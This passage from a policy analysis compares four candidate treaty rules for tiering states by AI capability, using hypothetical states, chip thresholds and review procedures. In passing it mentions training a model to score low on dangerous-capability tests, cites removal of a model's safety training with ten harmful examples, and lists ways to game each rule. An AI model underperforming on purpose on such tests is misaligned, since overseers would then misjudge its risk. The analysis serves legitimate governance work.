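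Developers could also evade the release tests by publishing through a subsidiary in a non-member state. The Diffusion Framework closed a similar gap by basing its rules on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and a treaty could do the same.

If the releasing state is outside the treaty, the rule does almost nothing about States A and B. Members could test the weights after release and penalise the developer, but the copies would remain. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons. Members could still control State C's teacher model if the company running it were in a member state.

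### Rule 2: Capability above the open-weight baseline

> A state's excess capability is the score of the best model under its jurisdiction minus the open-weight baseline. A state is in the upper tier if its excess capability is more than 5 points on the treaty's index. The treaty body shall recalculate the baseline every three months.

The clearest precedent for this rule is the Diffusion Framework, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but didn't apply to published weights. It also excluded any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. For example, if matching the best open-weight model took 3×10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2×10^26 would need no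 licence, even though it exceeded the original threshold.

The framework also covered closed models built on open ones, but only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5×10^25 operations and 25 per cent of the total. State B's fine-tuning is about 80,000 times too small to be covered, and State C's distillation is about 4,000 times too small. State D's entire run is a fifth of the main threshold. The framework would therefore have controlled none of the four states' models.

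A sensible argument for comparing models in this way is that if a foreign customer can download an equally good model for free, refusing to export a closed one costs the seller money and protects nobody. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control on weights largely symbolic. No model was above the threshold when the rule came out, so the rule had little chance to show any effect before the government withdrew it.

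The framework sorted countries into three tiers, mainly by their relations with the United States. Eighteen allies had nearly unrestricted access to American chips, about two dozen adversaries had almost none, and most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) notes that the middle tier included India and almost two dozen NATO members, and warns that some of them might see the conditions as coercion. Companies such as Nvidia and Oracle lobbied against the framework, and opponents argued that it would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

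A treaty version would measure performance instead of estimating it from compute. Suppose the open-weight baseline is 150 on the treaty's index and the best closed model scores 158, matching the 8-point gap Epoch AI has measured. State A runs the best open-weight model, so its excess is zero. State B's medical training hardly affects its score on a general index. State C's small student model is probably below the baseline. State D may have used about as much compute as Moonshot did for Kimi K3, so its excess could also be near zero. If so, all four states would be in the lower tier.

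The burden would fall only on the states with the strongest closed models, which would have to give the treaty body access to models they had not yet released. Without scores for those models, nobody can calculate these states' excess. The 5-point threshold is also smaller than the 7.8-point margin of error calculated earlier for a difference between two models, so a state could change tier by chance.

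As with the Montreal formula, a state could lower its tier by publishing its best weights. If China's developers published all their weights, China's excess would be zero and it would share a tier with State A, even though it could train the next frontier model. The release would also reduce every other state's excess. If someone outside the treaty published a model equal to the frontier, the upper tier would be empty the next time the treaty body recalculated the baseline.

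The most serious fault is that subtracting the baseline leaves out danger that is common to everyone. In the table, the frontier and the baseline both rise by 14 points a year, and models that score above 165 are dangerous in anyone's hands. State A always installs the newest open-weight model.

| Year | Frontier | Open-weight baseline | Excess at the frontier | State A's excess | Is State A's model dangerous? |
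|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 158 | 150 | 8 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 172 | 164 | 8 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 186 | 178 | 8 | 0 | Yes |

Open-weight models cross the danger line after about 13 months, but neither excess changes. The Firefox attacks suggest that this problem is not just hypothetical. GLM-5.3 is public, so any state could use it for such attacks and still have an excess of zero.

The treaty body could repair the rule by subtracting the best score among only those open-weight models that have passed its danger tests. If the best such model scored 164 in year 2, State A's excess would be 178 − 164, or 14. But about a hundred states could run the same download, and they would all enter the upper tier together. The repaired rule would therefore work much like a fixed danger line.

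### Rule 3: Separate duties for making and running models

Three rules could handle acquired capability. First, each state would have to license every training run above 10^24 FLOP under its jurisdiction and admit inspectors to the facility. Second, each state would have to require every operator under its jurisdiction that uses more than 10^17 operations per second for inference, on owned or rented hardware, to protect unpublished weights, control misuse and keep records. Serious incidents would have to be reported to the treaty body within 72 hours. Third, the treaty body would place each state in a making tier and, separately, in a running tier.

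With two separate scales, a state can have heavy duties as an operator and none as a developer. State A's 64 chips are below the inference threshold of about 100 H100s. If it expands to 6,400 chips, it enters the upper tier as an operator but stays in the lower tier as a developer. State D is in the upper tier on both scales. States B and C have no duties on either scale, because their training runs are far below 10^24 FLOP and their clusters are too small.

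No source seems to propose this pair of tiers, but both draw on published work. The training clause replaces the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues with a licence, and the inference threshold comes from *A Narrow Path*. The Diffusion Framework supplies detailed security duties. It required certain data centres to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used, log how people used the models, and retain compliance records for five years.

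Weight security makes sense for State C's student or State D's model, but State A gains nothing by securing a file anyone can download. Its duties should concern use: who may give the model tasks, which systems it can reach, and whether anyone may retrain it. Retraining matters because it can easily remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training.

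Woodward and Rogoyski give another reason to regulate operators. They argue that much of the near-term risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain capable models, and that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release. They add that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without owning a frontier model. States that could never afford frontier training could therefore still meet this duty.

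Inspectors would need evidence about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text could still pass in and out, but the groups couldn't efficiently share a large training run. State A could divide its 6,400 chips into 50 such groups and show that it was only an operator. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access.

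The groups could still carry out smaller runs. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to perform 10^24 operations, but could finish State C's distillation in 33 hours. The rule therefore separates State A from State D quite well but misses State C.

Misuse is much harder to verify than chip use. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring every copy of a deployed model requires knowing about all of its inference, and suggest strong security to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. That could work for a closed model but not for Kimi K3, because anyone can copy its weights. The treaty body would instead depend on operators' records, interviews and whistleblowers.

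An operator could also divide its service among several ministries with 64 chips each. The treaty could prevent this by adding together all the chips a government or company controls, at home and abroad. A small cluster would still be exempt, even though it could make 26 attempts a day at the simulated network attack. A lower threshold for models that fail the danger tests would help in principle, but inspectors would rarely find clusters that small unless their operators declared them.

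Scher and colleagues would ban the large training runs that this clause licenses. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system human values. If so, a regulator would be licensing something it can't judge. They also think a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain perhaps a couple of years.

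Under their draft, the open-weight baseline would rise much more slowly, since nobody could legally train a larger base model. They admit that the agreement would forgo benefits, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and end the American lead, and that governments don't yet have the will to sign it. A negotiator who shares their view of the danger could write the ban into the first clause and leave the second unchanged, because a ban on new models doesn't address misuse of existing ones.

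Even light duties may be unfair to states with little compute. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which only 30 offer AI chips in those regions. A ministry in any other country has to rent compute abroad, and expensive duties might drive it to a provider that keeps no records. Gomes warns that restricting access without an alternative moves activity out of sight in this way, and he considers subsidised access to monitored cloud services as one remedy. A treaty could offer this access to small states that accept the operator duties, and Woodward and Rogoyski's proposal for pooled regional capability would spread the cost further.

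The operator duties would still apply if the releasing state were outside the treaty, because they depend on who runs the model. This is the rule's main advantage over Rule 1. However, the rule can't bind operators in non-member states, and a member could buy answers from one of those operators through an API without using any counted chips.

### Rule 4: A capability score that triggers a review

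A treaty could require its governing body to open a review when a model under a state's jurisdiction scores above the treaty's danger threshold and the state is not in the upper tier for making models. The score alone would not change the state's tier. Within 90 days, an expert panel would report where the model came from, whether the state could train a successor, and how many copies it can run. The treaty body would then assign the state duties for making models, running them, both or neither. If the state refused access to the weights, training records or chip records for 30 days, the panel would presume that the state trained the model itself and runs it on all its known chips. The state could rebut this presumption at any time by granting access.

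Suppose none of the four states is yet in the upper making tier and all of their models cross the danger line. The panel can easily trace the models of States A and B to their public originals, so it mainly needs to count the chips. Each state has 64, so neither receives any duties. State D receives both kinds of duties because it has 6,500 chips and its records show that it trained its model from scratch.

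State C is the difficult case because the panel has to judge whether it can keep improving its model, whatever the panel finds out about the teacher. A state that depends on one foreign API and 64 chips probably can't train a successor from scratch. If it also has a large chip order and an experienced reinforcement-learning team, the panel might give it making duties before it reaches 10^24 FLOP.

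No published proposal seems to combine these steps, though some supply parts. Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections, and Finke considers an expert council for a different decision, whether to relax limits on AI. He warns that governments may disagree with a council's broad judgements about risk and may see the council as a threat to their sovereignty, so he also considers giving it more specific questions. For that reason, the panel here reports on three matters and the treaty body decides the duties.

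The 90-day limit should end a review before a state could build a frontier data centre from nothing, since Finke reports that the quickest construction took about four months. State A might face a second review ten days after the first ended, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after its deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights. The panel should therefore reuse its findings if a state installs another public model on the same chips.

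A single release could overwhelm the treaty body if it triggered reviews everywhere. If 98 states downloaded the same dangerous model and each review occupied four inspectors, the body would need 392 inspectors at once. A short procedure for unchanged downloads would reduce that number. If 90 of those states could prove that they used the public file and declared their chips, only eight would need a full review, and 32 inspectors would be enough.

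Once the treaty body has proved the score, the state has to explain it. Without the presumption, a state that refused access would do better than one that cooperated. International courts have accepted something similar. In the Corfu Channel case, the judges allowed greater reliance on inference because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where the evidence lay.

An honest state may still refuse because the model contains military secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe protected areas on chips that run only code both sides have approved, so that inspectors could test a model without seeing its weights. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Until more secure chips exist, the panel might have to use a guarded computer that both sides have inspected. The presumption should also affect only the state's tier and never count as proof that it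 broke the treaty.

A state could avoid the review by training its model to score low on tests for dangerous capabilities, or use up the 90 days by delivering its logs late. To discourage delay, the treaty could pause the deadline while the state owes documents and require incident reports from the first day. A rival could harass a state by repeatedly demanding reviews, so the treaty body should require a verified test result before opening each one.

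If the releaser is outside the treaty, the panel can still test the public weights and compare them with the state's copy, but it may be unable to get the original training order or the teacher company's account records. The presumption should not apply to State C in this case, because it is meant for a state's own refusal, and State C can't force a foreign company to cooperate. The panel would have to report that it could not identify the teacher, and then base State C's duties on the state's chips, staff and training records.

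### Choosing between the rules

Rule 3 seems the best default. It gives State A duties in proportion to its use of a model without treating it as a developer, and it works no matter who published the weights. It doesn't cover State C, but Rule 4 could if the treaty body saved full reviews for states whose scores were much higher than their own training would explain. The release tests in Rule 1 are worth adding because only they happen before anyone can copy a model. Rule 2 can help decide which closed models are worth controlling, but it is a poor basis for tiers.

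| | Rule 1: domestic training and release duties | Rule 2: excess over the baseline | Rule 3: making and running | Rule 4: review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A, 64 chips | Lower tier | Lower tier | Lower tier on both scales | Short review, no new duties |
| State A, 6,400 chips | Lower tier | Lower tier | Upper running tier | Short review, running duties |
| State B | Lower tier | Lower tier | Lower tier on both scales | Review, probably no new duties |
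| State C | Lower tier, but the teacher company must stop unauthorised collection | Probably lower tier | Lower tier on both scales | Full review, result depends on its ability to train a successor |
| State D | Upper tier | Probably lower tier | Upper tier on both scales | Making and running duties |
| Who bears the burden | Releasing states and developers | States with the best closed models | Developers and large operators | Treaty body first, then the reviewed state |
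| Main evidence | Test reports, training and customer records | Scores of public and unreleased models | Chip records, inspections, operators' logs | Scores, weights, training and chip records |
| Easiest way to game it | Publish from a non-member state | Publish the best weights | Split or hide the chips | Fail the tests on purpose |
| If the releaser is outside the treaty | Release tests fail | Its releases can empty the upper tier | Operator duties still apply | Review continues with less evidence |
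| Published source | Parts: *Beyond the Binary* and Anthropic's testing proposal | Yes, for models: the Diffusion Framework | Parts: Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* and the Diffusion Framework | Parts: Scher and colleagues and Finke |
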